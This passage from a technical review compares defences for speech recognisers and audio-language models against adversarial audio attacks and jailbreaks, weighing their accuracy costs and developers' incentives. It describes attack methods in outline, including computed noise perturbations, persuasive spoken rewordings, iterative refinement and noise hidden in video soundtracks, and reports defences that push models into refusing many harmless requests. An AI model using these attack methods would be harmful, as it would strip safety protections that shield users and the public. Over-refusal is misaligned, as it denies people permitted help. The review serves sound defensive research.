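At its best, adversarial training raises the larger model's safety rate from 48.5% to 71.2% and the smaller one's from 7.6% to 33.3%. For the larger model, it beats ordinary safety tuning by 13 points at the weakest attack setting and 23 at the strongest.

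The amount of harmless speech matters as much as the attacks do. Adversarial training with only 25 hours of it left the larger model much less safe than ordinary safety tuning did. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, and Alexos and colleagues attribute its worse results with more to overfitting. The ordinary safety-tuned models seem to have trained on harmful questions alone in the last stage, so some of adversarial training's advantage over them could come from the extra harmless speech.

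The test had only 66 questions, all in synthetic speech. The larger model's scores of 71.2% and 48.5% correspond to 47 and 32 safe answers. The standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 39 points. For the smaller model, the results with the best and worst amounts of harmless speech differ by nine answers, which could be chance.

A language model judged whether the answers were safe, and it caught only 65% of those that human annotators labelled unsafe. If it missed the same share for every model and never flagged a safe answer, the larger model's true safety rates would be about 56% after adversarial training and 21% after ordinary safety tuning, a larger gain than the one measured. But those assumptions can't both hold, because the judge classified 92% of the smaller model's answers as unsafe after ordinary tuning, and dividing that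 by 0.65 gives more than 100%. The judge's error rate must vary between models, or it must also flag some safe answers. Either way, using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

The experiment provides almost no evidence of what the defence costs. Alexos and colleagues report no WER after adversarial training, although the model had learned to transcribe LibriSpeech, and no scores for recognising speakers, emotions or sounds. They also don't say whether the encoder's weights changed, so the result applies only to the model as a whole.

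They report that the share of answers relevant to the question rose slightly with adversarial training, from 83% to 86% for the larger model, but they measured this on harmful questions under attack. The earlier work from which they adapted their evaluation counts a refusal as a relevant answer, so a model that refused everything could get perfect scores for both safety and relevance. The larger model gave a safe answer to every harmful question when there was no attack, but this is reassuring only if it still answers harmless questions.

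### Drowning the perturbation in random noise

That earlier work is *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same Amazon team. They considered adversarial training impractical for language models because of the compute, and instead added random noise to every recording. The noise is meant to disrupt the adversarial perturbation while barely affecting an encoder that already copes with ordinary noise.

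The tests covered four audio-language models with a frozen conformer encoder and language models of 3 or 7 billion parameters. Without a defence, white-box attacks at an SNR of about 62 to 68 dB succeeded on 90% to 94% of the recordings. When the defender added noise to the same attacked recordings at an SNR of 60 dB, the attacks succeeded on only 3% to 8%. At 48 dB they succeeded on 0% to 4%, and louder noise brought little further improvement.

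Noise at 48 dB is so faint that it should hardly affect a recogniser. Peri and colleagues found no significant loss of helpfulness on 100 questions. If 10% of the answers changed between helpful and unhelpful, the standard error would be about 3 points, so they could have missed a small loss. They didn't report WER with the added noise.

The low success rates are for an attacker who computed the perturbations before the defender added anything. Peri and colleagues also tried attacks that took the defence into account, and these could get past it, but they succeeded less often and needed a more audible perturbation.

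Protecting transcription this way reduces accuracy much more. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested a similar defence, randomised smoothing, on Whisper-base. They added Gaussian noise to the waveform, without retraining the model, and measured WER on LibriSpeech test-clean.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
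| No added noise | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.03 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

The fainter noise greatly improves recognition under attack but nearly triples the errors on clean speech. The louder noise is worse in every column because it causes more recognition errors than it prevents by weakening the attack.

The difference in cost probably comes from how loud the noise has to be. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an SNR of about 14 dB. That is thousands of times the noise power Peri and colleagues needed at 48 dB, but the attacks on Whisper were also much louder than theirs. The added noise might have to be louder still against the 27 dB attacks of Nafez and colleagues.

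Olivier and Raj suggest that larger Whisper models might do better. Without any defence, random noise as loud as the speech gives Whisper-large a WER of 33%, compared with 78% for Whisper-base. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) added white noise to the input of Qwen2-Audio, a current audio-language model that has a Whisper encoder and a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Noise with an amplitude setting of about 0.02 still raised its WER from 2.6% to 7.3% on test-clean and from 5.3% to 21.3% on LibriSpeech's harder recordings. The two papers may not define amplitude in the same way, but noise clearly makes the larger model's transcription worse too.

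### Cleaning the recording first

A developer can also try to remove the perturbation before the recording reaches the encoder, instead of adding noise. Nafez and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Whisper-medium with ordinary fine-tuning: CleanUNet, a standard speech denoiser, and diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to reconstruct the recording from a noisier copy. They generated the attacks with the public model, without accounting for either defence. The table gives WER in percent.

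| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| CleanUNet | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Diffusion purification | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

Purification isn't worth using here because it more than doubles the errors on clean speech and still leaves a higher WER under attack than either kind of adversarial training.

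Denoising raises WER on clean audio by 1.3 points in Polish and 1.7 in Portuguese, about half as much as TransferBreaker, and needs no adversarial training. By the break-even formula, it breaks even in Polish when 5% of the audio is adversarial, compared with 7% for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 4% for TransferBreaker. But its WER under attack is still 64%, so it does little for a developer who needs usable transcripts of attacked audio.

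Denoising works far better against jailbreaks. When Djanibekov and colleagues put a different denoiser in front of Qwen2-Audio, the share of attacks that failed rose from 20.5% to 99.2%. The difference probably has more to do with the attacker's goal than with the quality of the denoiser. A jailbreak has to produce one particular kind of answer, and a slight change to the perturbation may be enough to prevent that, whereas an attack on transcription succeeds if it causes any wrong words. The perturbations that Nafez and colleagues used were also made on the public model and still worked on the fine-tuned one, so they may tolerate small changes unusually well.

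The denoiser raised Qwen2-Audio's WER from 2.6% to 3.4% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and from 5.3% to 6.8% on the harder ones. It also lowered the base version's accuracy at recognising emotions from 54.6% to 49.9%. Djanibekov and colleagues think the denoiser smooths away acoustic cues that the model needs. If so, a developer who chooses denoising to avoid the possible losses of adversarial training may get similar losses.

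### Changing activations during use

Djanibekov and colleagues' own defence, activation patching, tries to limit this damage by using the cleaned recording for only part of the computation. The model's layers contain many individual units, or neurons, and some react much more strongly to adversarial noise than others. The method has three steps:

1. Compare each neuron's average activation on clean and attacked recordings.
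2. Select the neurons that change most, usually between 5% and 20% of them.
3. When a new recording arrives, run the model on a cleaned copy as well, and give the selected neurons the values they had for that copy.

The neurons can be in the encoder or the language model. Djanibekov and colleagues also tried switching off the selected neurons and adding a constant to their activations. Adding a constant in the encoder raised WER to 86% on clean recordings, so a high rate of blocked jailbreaks there mostly meant the model no longer understood speech.

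The next table shows how well Qwen2-Audio performs on unattacked recordings. Chat quality is scored from 1 to 10 on questions about speech, music and other sounds. Emotion accuracy is for the base version of the model.

| Defence | WER, clean recordings | WER, harder recordings | Chat quality | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 5.25 | 6.77 | 54.6 |
| Denoising | 3.40 | 6.80 | 6.28 | 49.9 |
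| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.86 | 6.27 | 6.41 | 52.8 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.15 | 5.89 | 6.80 | 56.1 |

Patching the encoder adds only 0.2 points to WER on clean recordings but lowers chat quality and emotion accuracy. Patching the language model gives a slightly higher WER but no apparent loss in chat quality or emotion accuracy, and the small gains in those two scores are probably due to chance. The encoder's neurons may carry more of the faint acoustic detail that the denoiser removes than the language model's do.

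These are the most complete utility figures for any defence discussed here, and the losses are small, but the robustness figures come from a different version of the defence. Djanibekov and colleagues blocked up to 99% of jailbreaks by patching in activations from the original clean recordings, which a real defender would not have. For the utility tests, they used denoised audio, as a real system would. The jailbreak rate with denoised patches could therefore be higher, though perhaps not by much, since denoising alone blocked 99.2% of the attacks. They should have measured robustness and utility on the same system.

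They also argue that their defence holds against an attacker with full access to the model. Their attacker had that access but computed the perturbations on the undefended model. This is an easier test than the one Alexos and colleagues used, where the attacker targeted the adversarially trained model.

The current version of patching also triples the computation for each request, and denoising takes additional time. Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training but adds none afterwards, so it could require less in total for a heavily used model.

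### Harmless requests refused

Comparing defences properly requires the same measures for each. Feng and colleagues propose three for audio jailbreaks: the share of attacks that succeed, the share of harmless requests the model refuses, and the delay before the user gets an answer. The work on adversarial training most obviously lacks the second, which matters because training a model on thousands of refusals could well make it refuse too much.

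Feng and colleagues measured all three on ten open audio-language models, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The two defences were VoiceShield, a separate Whisper-based classifier that blocks suspicious recordings, and a written instruction telling the model to be careful. The attacks changed the wording or sound of a request without access to the weights, so the results don't show how well either defence handles computed noise. The table gives averages in percent.

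| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| Defensive instruction | 6.4 | 46.1 |

The undefended models already refuse one harmless request in six, so only the increase in that rate is due to the defence. VoiceShield adds 13.6 percentage points and the instruction adds 29.0. If a service received equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, both defences would refuse about 1.6 or 1.7 extra harmless requests for each attack they stopped. The instruction stops more attacks, but its ratio is no better. Real services get far more harmless requests than attacks, so the ratio would be much worse for both.

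The delays are small by comparison. For requests that every model answered, VoiceShield raised the average time from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. The instruction lowered it to 4.5 seconds, but only because the answers became shorter. A defence can therefore look efficient while making the model less useful, which is one reason to report delay alongside refusals.

Feng and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, activation patching or added noise. Nobody seems to have measured how often an adversarially trained audio-language model refuses harmless requests.

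### The defences side by side

The table below collects the main results. Arrows run from the undefended model to the defended one, and WER changes are in points. For adversarial training, "undefended" means a model given ordinary fine-tuning or ordinary safety tuning.

| Defence and model | Cost without attack | Result under attack | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning, Whisper-medium, Polish | WER +3.3 | WER 86.7% → 44.0% | Transferred, 27 dB |
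| Same model | WER +3.3 | WER 57.0%, undefended figure not reported | White-box, 27 dB |
| TransferBreaker, Whisper-medium, Polish | WER +2.4 | WER 86.7% → 24.2% | Transferred, 27 dB |
| Same model | WER +2.4 | WER 57.5%, undefended figure not reported | White-box, 27 dB |
| CleanUNet, Whisper-medium, Polish | WER +1.3 | WER 86.7% → 64.2% | Transferred, 27 dB, ignoring the defence |
| Diffusion purification, Whisper-medium, Polish | WER +13.5 | WER 86.7% → 51.8% | Transferred, 27 dB, ignoring the defence |
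| Randomised smoothing, Whisper-base, English | WER +6.2 | WER 90.3% → 35.6% | White-box, 35 dB |
| Adversarial training, larger FLAN-T5 model | Not measured | Unsafe answers 51.5% → 28.8% | White-box jailbreak, above 50 dB |
| Random noise at 48 dB, four audio-language models | WER not measured, little change in helpfulness | Jailbreaks 90–94% → 0–4% | Jailbreak, 62–68 dB, ignoring the defence |
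| Denoising, Qwen2-Audio | WER +0.8 | Jailbreaks 79.5% → 0.8% | Jailbreak, ignoring the defence |
| Activation patching, Qwen2-Audio | WER +0.2 to +1.0 | Jailbreaks 79.5% → about 1% at best | Jailbreak, ignoring the defence |
| VoiceShield, ten models | Harmless refusals +13.6 | Jailbreaks 24.5% → 16.5% | Changed wording or sound |
| Defensive instruction, ten models | Harmless refusals +29.0 | Jailbreaks 24.5% → 6.4% | Changed wording or sound |

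Only the six Polish rows share a model, a test set and a baseline. Even among these, white-box results are not comparable with transferred ones, and CleanUNet and purification would probably do worse against an attacker who adapted to them. The English WER increases start from much lower error rates. Smoothing adds 6.2 points, which nearly triples Whisper-base's error rate, while standard adversarial fine-tuning adds 3.3 points to Whisper-medium's in Polish, an increase of about a third.

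The jailbreak rows also differ from one another. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the answer matched certain phrases, so a meaningless answer could pass as safe. Peri and colleagues required the answer to be both unsafe and relevant. Alexos and colleagues counted every unsafe answer that their judge detected. The attacks also differed in strength. A model that starts with a 94% attack success rate has more room to improve than one that starts at 51.5%.

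The defences in the table faced different attackers, so its figures don't show that adversarial training is the worst way to stop jailbreaks. Adversarial training left 29% of the answers unsafe when the attacker worked against the finished defence. Faint random noise left at most 4% of the attacks successful, with almost no overhead, but the attacker didn't know there was a defence. The two defences could be tested on the same FLAN-T5 model, since both teams used it with a conformer encoder. Each would face attacks computed with the defence in place, at the same SNR, and the researchers would report WER and the refusal rate for harmless requests alongside the number of jailbreaks.

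## Whether developers of open audio-language models would accept the costs

Developers of open audio-language models probably wouldn't accept the costs of adversarial training in their main releases. Adversarial training raised errors by 11% to 31% across the four recognisers that Nafez and colleagues tested. An increase of that size would push the most accurate model on a public leaderboard down to eighth place or lower. Developers accept smaller losses for benefits that users notice, such as more languages or faster transcription. A separate robust version of the encoder seems more plausible, as does adversarial fine-tuning by the companies that build products on the encoder.

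### What the technical reports describe

In April 2026, Alibaba published its report on Qwen3.5-Omni and NVIDIA published its report on Audio Flamingo Next. Mistral described its open audio-language models in *Voxtral* (2025) and a recogniser for live speech in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026). The table shows where each encoder came from and which results the developers chose to present.

| Technical report | Encoder | Training audio | Main results | Audio safety results |
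|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | Trained from scratch | 40 million hours for the encoder | WER of 1.11% on clean LibriSpeech, 82.2 on MMAU | None given separately |
| *Audio Flamingo Next* | Whisper, trained further | About 1 million hours for the whole model | WER of 1.54% on clean LibriSpeech, 74.2 on MMAU | 98.8 on spoken AdvBench |
| *Voxtral* | Whisper-large-v3 | "Large-scale corpus" | Lowest WER of the systems compared on short English recordings and Common Voice | None in the main results |
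| *Voxtral Realtime* | Trained from scratch | "Large-scale dataset" in 13 languages | WER close to Whisper's with a delay of about half a second | None in the main results |

None of the training descriptions in these reports mentions adversarial training of the encoder. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) describes in detail how NVIDIA trained an earlier version of its encoder, including the 128 processors, the five epochs and the individual datasets, but it doesn't mention attacks either. A developer could have trained on attacks without reporting it, but would have had reason to advertise a robust encoder. None of these developers seems to have explained the omission, so their motives can only be inferred from how they choose and present their models.

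A shortage of transcribed speech can't be the reason, at least for Alibaba. It transcribed those 40 million hours with its own recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, and could use the same transcripts to compute attacks.

The developers' own safety tests for audio are limited. VoiceBench, a broad test of spoken dialogue, includes a spoken version of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Audio Flamingo Next scores 98.8 on AdvBench, its predecessor 98.3 and Qwen2.5-Omni 99.6. Alibaba gives only an overall VoiceBench score for Qwen3.5-Omni (93.1). The requests contain no adversarial noise and the AdvBench scores are already close to 100, so a robust encoder couldn't improve them noticeably. NVIDIA added about 386,000 training samples for safety and instruction following, though, and its researchers say earlier audio-language models had largely overlooked both.

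Outside researchers test more widely. *SpeechJBB* (2026), for example, tests seven open models and two proprietary ones with spoken jailbreaks that switch between languages. Audio Flamingo 3 had to transcribe each request first, because when given the recording directly it tended to describe the sound instead of answering. Tests like these can embarrass a developer into improving the model's refusals, but they don't pressure anyone to make the encoder resist adversarial noise.

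### How close the leading models are

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognisers and audio-language models, with results as of 27 March 2026. The next table gives the average WER of six open models on short English recordings, and what it would be if adversarial training increased their errors by 11% or 31%.

| Model | Average WER | With 11% more errors | With 31% more errors |
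|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42 | 6.02 | 7.10 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52 | 6.13 | 7.23 |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | 5.76 | 6.39 | 7.55 |
| Microsoft Phi 4 Multimodal | 6.02 | 6.68 | 7.89 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62 | 7.35 | 8.67 |
| OpenAI Whisper-large-v3 | 7.44 | 8.26 | 9.75 |

The first and tenth models are only 0.63 points apart. If Cohere's model made 11% more errors, it would fall from first place to eighth. With 31% more, it would be seventeenth at best, and the same increase would leave the Qwen, Microsoft and Mistral models with more errors than Whisper-large-v3 makes now.

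A higher word error rate (WER) would be a particular problem for Mistral because it started from Whisper's encoder. Mistral's Voxtral Small has an average WER of 3.70% on five European languages, the lowest of any open model that Srivastav and colleagues list. Whisper-large-v3 has an average of 4.81%. A 31% increase would raise Voxtral Small's WER to 4.85%, eliminating its improvement over Whisper.

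These projections could be too optimistic, since the relative increase may be larger in languages with lower error rates. However, Whisper-large-v3-turbo's Portuguese WER rose by only 0.3 points, a relative increase of about 2%. The same relative increase would raise Voxtral Small's Portuguese WER from 4.4% to about 4.5%, still the lowest among the open models in the comparison.

Developers pay attention to differences much smaller than 11%. NVIDIA's researchers present Audio Flamingo Next's 1.54% WER on clean LibriSpeech as a new low for audio-language models, although its predecessor had 1.57%. Qwen3.5-Omni reached 1.11% in the same month. An 11% increase would raise Audio Flamingo Next's WER to 1.71%, worse than the 1.67% NVIDIA's researchers measured for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal.

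Mistral's design choices support the same conclusion. Mistral tried training without Whisper's padding of short recordings and found almost no loss in English, but the French error rate rose by about 0.5 points, so it kept the padding. It also tried passing 6.25 vectors per second to the language model instead of 12.5, which halved the length of the audio sequence. Mistral rejected this change because it raised the French error rate by more than a point. By comparison, standard adversarial fine-tuning adds 1.8 to 5.7 points on average, though from a higher starting error rate.

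Developers who take an encoder from someone else also choose it by its results on clean audio. For *OmniVinci* (2025), an NVIDIA model that handles video and sound, the researchers tried the encoders of Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 using a tenth of their audio training data. Audio Flamingo 3's encoder did better on LibriSpeech and MMAU. A robust version of that encoder would probably have lost to the original, because neither benchmark measures robustness.

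### Losses that developers already accept

Developers regularly release models that are less accurate than they could be, even though the leaderboard margins make an 11% loss look too large to accept. The table shows WER on short English recordings, with the first three rows taken from the leaderboard and the last two from Mistral's own tests.

| Change | Benefit | WER before | WER after | Relative increase |
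|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B, v2 to v3 | 25 languages instead of 1 | 6.05 | 6.32 | 4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 to turbo | Faster transcription | 7.44 | 7.83 | 5% |
| NVIDIA Canary 1B to 1B v2 | 25 languages instead of 4 | 6.50 | 7.15 | 10% |
| Voxtral Realtime, delay cut from 2.4 to 0.48 seconds | Text appears sooner | 7.72 | 8.47 | 10% |
| Voxtral Realtime, delay cut from 2.4 to 0.24 seconds | Text appears sooner | 7.72 | 9.95 | 29% |

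The size of the performance loss alone therefore doesn't rule out adversarial training. Two of these changes reduce performance by nearly as much as the low end of the range, and the shortest delay reduces it by nearly as much as the high end. Mistral lets the user choose the delay, since a single model can run at any of these delays.

Models can also be popular despite a lower rank. Whisper-large-v3 makes 37% more errors than the leader, but nearly a third of the open models on the leaderboard derive from Whisper. Srivastav and colleagues attribute Whisper's popularity to its pretraining on many languages.

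Robustness probably differs from other features in that users can't see it. Users who need Italian or live captions notice immediately whether a model provides them, but those who install a robust encoder see only the extra errors and may never learn whether an attack failed. This is again a guess about motives, but it suggests that publishing a measure of robustness would change developers' decisions more than modestly reducing the extra errors on clean audio.

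A leaderboard could add a test of adversarial robustness fairly easily. The organisers could compute attacks on Whisper once, store the recordings and run every model on them, including commercial services whose weights they can't see. But this test would favour models unrelated to Whisper. A model with a different encoder could score well because attacks on Whisper transfer poorly to it, and still fail badly under an attack on its own weights, so open models would need a white-box test as well.

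### Robust encoders for images

Developers of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have already had this choice. Many of these models have used CLIP, an encoder that learns by matching images to their captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned it adversarially without any labels. With $h$ for the encoder in training and $h_0$ for the original one, their objective was

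$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| h_\theta(x+\delta) - h_0(x) \big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

This is almost the same as the matching term in TransferBreaker, except that it is the entire loss and the attack tries to maximise it. The attack moves the output for the altered image as far as it can from the original encoder's output for the clean image, and training moves it back towards that clean output.

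Schlarmann and colleagues could put the new encoder into existing models such as LLaVA without retraining them, because its outputs stay close to the old encoder's. Noise that had made LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice then mostly stopped working. But the models also got worse at describing ordinary images and answering questions about them, and this decline grew with the perturbation budget used in training.

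No widely used open vision-language model seems to use an adversarially trained image encoder by default. Developers could have adopted one without retraining anything, so compute and the difficulty of integration don't explain this very well. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images and a lack of demand are more likely reasons.

A less discouraging explanation is that the encoder became outdated. Developers have moved on from the original CLIP. Qwen3.5-Omni, for instance, uses a later image encoder, SigLIP2. Speech encoders change just as quickly. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, from September 2025, describes an encoder that was trained on 20 million hours of audio and produces 12.5 vectors per second. Seven months later, its successor had been trained on twice as much audio and produced half as many vectors per second. Whoever maintains a robust version would have to repeat the work for each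 new encoder.

### Jailbreaks without computed noise

Adversarial training can't stop attacks that persuade the language model with words. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio-language models on 246 harmful requests and found such attacks very effective. In one attack, GPT-4 wrote 40 persuasive versions of each request and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. On most of the models, more than 90% of the requests had at least one version that succeeded.

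Even Peng and colleagues' strongest attack on audio, AdvWave, depended on wording. One version of AdvWave uses the model's gradients and another uses only its replies. They used the second because it worked better. GPT-4o refined the text of each request over 30 rounds, and the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time on average. Even a perfectly robust encoder would pass the refined request on to the language model accurately.

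Other attacks in the benchmark alter the sound with ordinary editing. One makes 600 random variations of each recording and counts as a success if any of them works. Adversarial training might help a little against these attacks, as it did with telephone compression, but the edits can be much larger than the noise it prepares a model for. Many attacks are also quick, and an attacker can reach a success rate of around 40% with 10 seconds of processing per request.

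Even without an attack, the models complied with 21.5% of the harmful requests when a synthetic voice read them out, compared with 17.0% when they received them as text. Better safety training for spoken requests would address this directly, and it seems a more sensible first step than training a robust encoder.

A developer concerned only with jailbreaks therefore has good reason not to use adversarial training, but the alternatives are still weak. The best defensive instruction that Peng and colleagues tried lowered the average jailbreak success rate by 19.6 points, and the best filter on the model's answers lowered it by 18.0. Newer defences are designed specifically for audio. *AEGIS* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, covers six open models, including Voxtral Small and Phi-4-multimodal. Its evaluation includes a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless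 requests that resemble harmful ones, to check for excessive refusals.

The argument doesn't apply to transcription. Someone who wants to ruin the transcript of another person's speech can't do it by choosing persuasive words, and loud noise would reveal the attack. The natural method is to add faint noise computed to cause errors, and adversarial training is the defence that has worked best against it so far.

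### Attackers who hold the weights

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing, and then has no need for a jailbreak. One could argue that a developer who publishes weights therefore gains nothing by hardening the encoder, since the people most determined to misuse the model will fine-tune it instead.

This is right about people who run their own copy, but in many attacks the attacker doesn't own the copy. Suppose someone hides adversarial noise in the soundtrack of a popular video, and a viewer's assistant processes it. The attacker can study the public weights for as long as necessary, but can't retrain the copy on the viewer's phone or on a company's server. If that copy has a robust encoder, the noise has to fool that encoder.

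Removing safety training is also irrelevant to attacks on transcripts, because nobody gains by retraining their own recogniser to make mistakes. Open weights do allow white-box attacks, under which the defended recognisers still got more than half the words wrong. Open weights therefore weaken the protection without making it pointless.

### Who pays and who benefits

One public encoder can end up in many products. Alibaba built Qwen2-Audio's encoder from Whisper-large-v3, and Naver reused that encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). Naver kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout training, so an attacker can download an exact copy of the encoder in Naver's model. Fine-tuning the encoder wouldn't have removed this weakness, since attacks computed on public recognisers raised the average WER of fine-tuned private recognisers to 92.6%.

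The developer of a public encoder supplies the compute for adversarial training and loses leaderboard position, while much of the benefit goes to companies that build on the encoder and to their users. Economists would call that benefit an externality. Many of these companies and users have never heard of the problem, so they can't ask for a solution. Left to themselves, developers will tend to provide less robustness than everyone together would be willing to pay for.

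That is the best argument for a robust public release, but it overlooks one thing. The attacker can download the robust encoder too.

TransferBreaker protects a private model so well because the attacker has only the undefended public model to work with. If the public model is itself robust, the attacker will compute the attack on the robust version. A company that uses the released weights unchanged then faces a white-box attack. The results for Whisper-medium in Polish show how much this matters:

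| Public model | What the deploying company does | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.7 |
| Robust | Uses the released weights unchanged | 57.0 |
| Ordinary | TransferBreaker, attacker trains a lookalike | 44.1 |
| Ordinary | TransferBreaker, attacker uses the public model | 24.2 |

In the second row, the developer has released a model like the one Nafez and colleagues trained with standard adversarial fine-tuning. A robust release would lower WER under attack by about 30 points for a company that takes no precautions. A company that defends its own private copy would do better still, even against an attacker who knows the method. The public release is therefore most valuable to companies that would never defend their own copies, and they may well be the majority.

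If the company fine-tunes the robust model on its own clean recordings, the model could become either easier or harder to attack. Its weights would differ from the public ones, so the attack might transfer less well. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the model to stay robust, so some of the protection may be lost. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for speech.

The same uncertainty affects the developer's own training, because an encoder that was robust at the start might not be robust at the end. Alibaba and NVIDIA both first connect the encoder to a frozen language model and later train everything together. Alibaba's joint stage alone uses about 4 trillion tokens. The developer would therefore need to train against attacks late in the process, or freeze the encoder as Naver did.

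Developers have different incentives. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access to the model would keep some of the benefit of adversarial training, because it would protect its own service. A company that trains its own encoder and keeps it private has less to worry about from public weights. Alibaba seems to have moved in that direction. It published the weights of Qwen3-Omni, but The Decoder reported at the launch of Qwen3.5-Omni that the new model was available only as an online service. If the developers with the largest budgets stop publishing their encoders, robust public encoders will have to come from companies with less compute to spare.

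### A separate robust version

A developer could keep the ordinary encoder as its main release and publish a robust version alongside it. The main model's leaderboard scores would not change. Developers already commonly publish several versions of a model. For example, NVIDIA released Audio Flamingo Next in three, for general questions, extended reasoning and detailed captions.

The extra compute would be a tiny fraction of what a large developer uses for pretraining. If the developer keeps the robust encoder's output close to the original's, as Schlarmann and colleagues did with CLIP, existing language models might be able to use the new encoder without retraining. This worked for images, but no one has published a test of it on an audio-language model.

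NVIDIA's encoder would be a good candidate for adversarial training. It learned from captions that combine a transcript with a description of the other sounds and of the speaker's pitch, emotion, mood and speed. If the training attacks were designed to make these captions wrong, the encoder would have to preserve much more than the words, which might avoid some of the losses that adversarial training on transcripts alone could cause. NVIDIA has also committed to releasing the weights, training data and code of Audio Flamingo Next, so a university group could attempt the training without the company's help. But the licence allows only research use, so companies couldn't put the result into products.

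A separate robust version would help only those who choose it, and most developers would presumably keep comparing encoders on LibriSpeech and MMAU and pick the ordinary one. But researchers could finally measure what a complete audio-language model loses by using a robust encoder, and companies with a particular reason to fear attacks would have an encoder to build on.

### Fine-tuning by the companies that deploy the model

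Alternatively, each company could do its own adversarial fine-tuning, for example with TransferBreaker, which took under a day for Whisper-medium. The company would then pay for its own protection and decide how many extra errors it can tolerate.

Many companies already fine-tune public encoders for other reasons, and *Whisper-AuT* describes one example. For these companies, adding attacks is a modest change to the training program, but it makes training take about twelve times as long.

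Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The company has to know that attacks on the public model will work on its own model, and it needs staff who can run and test the defence. Repeating this work in hundreds of companies is wasteful compared with one robust release. But a company that does it gets stronger protection and doesn't depend on a developer's willingness to accept lower leaderboard scores.

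### Products where one attack does serious harm

Either kind of robust encoder makes most sense in products where an error caused by an attacker is much worse than an ordinary one. The break-even formula can take this into account. If an error caused by an attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, the defence breaks even when attacked audio makes up a share

$$p = \frac{c}{c + k\,g}$$

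of the words, where $c$ is the loss on clean speech and $g$ the gain under attack. For standard adversarial fine-tuning, these were 3.9 and 49.8 points on average under transferred attacks. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold is the 7% calculated earlier. If an error caused by an attack is 100 times as harmful, it falls to 0.08%, or about one word in 1,300. For TransferBreaker it is about one in 2,600.

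The value of $k$ depends on what happens after a mistake. When a voice assistant in a car garbles a command, the driver can usually repeat it, so the harm may be no greater than that of any other misunderstanding. A mistake matters more when a program screens thousands of hours of recordings for threats, because nobody listens to the recordings it doesn't flag and attackers have an obvious reason to evade detection. Dictation and subtitles probably fall well short of either threshold, since a company would have to accept errors that its customers see every day in exchange for robustness.
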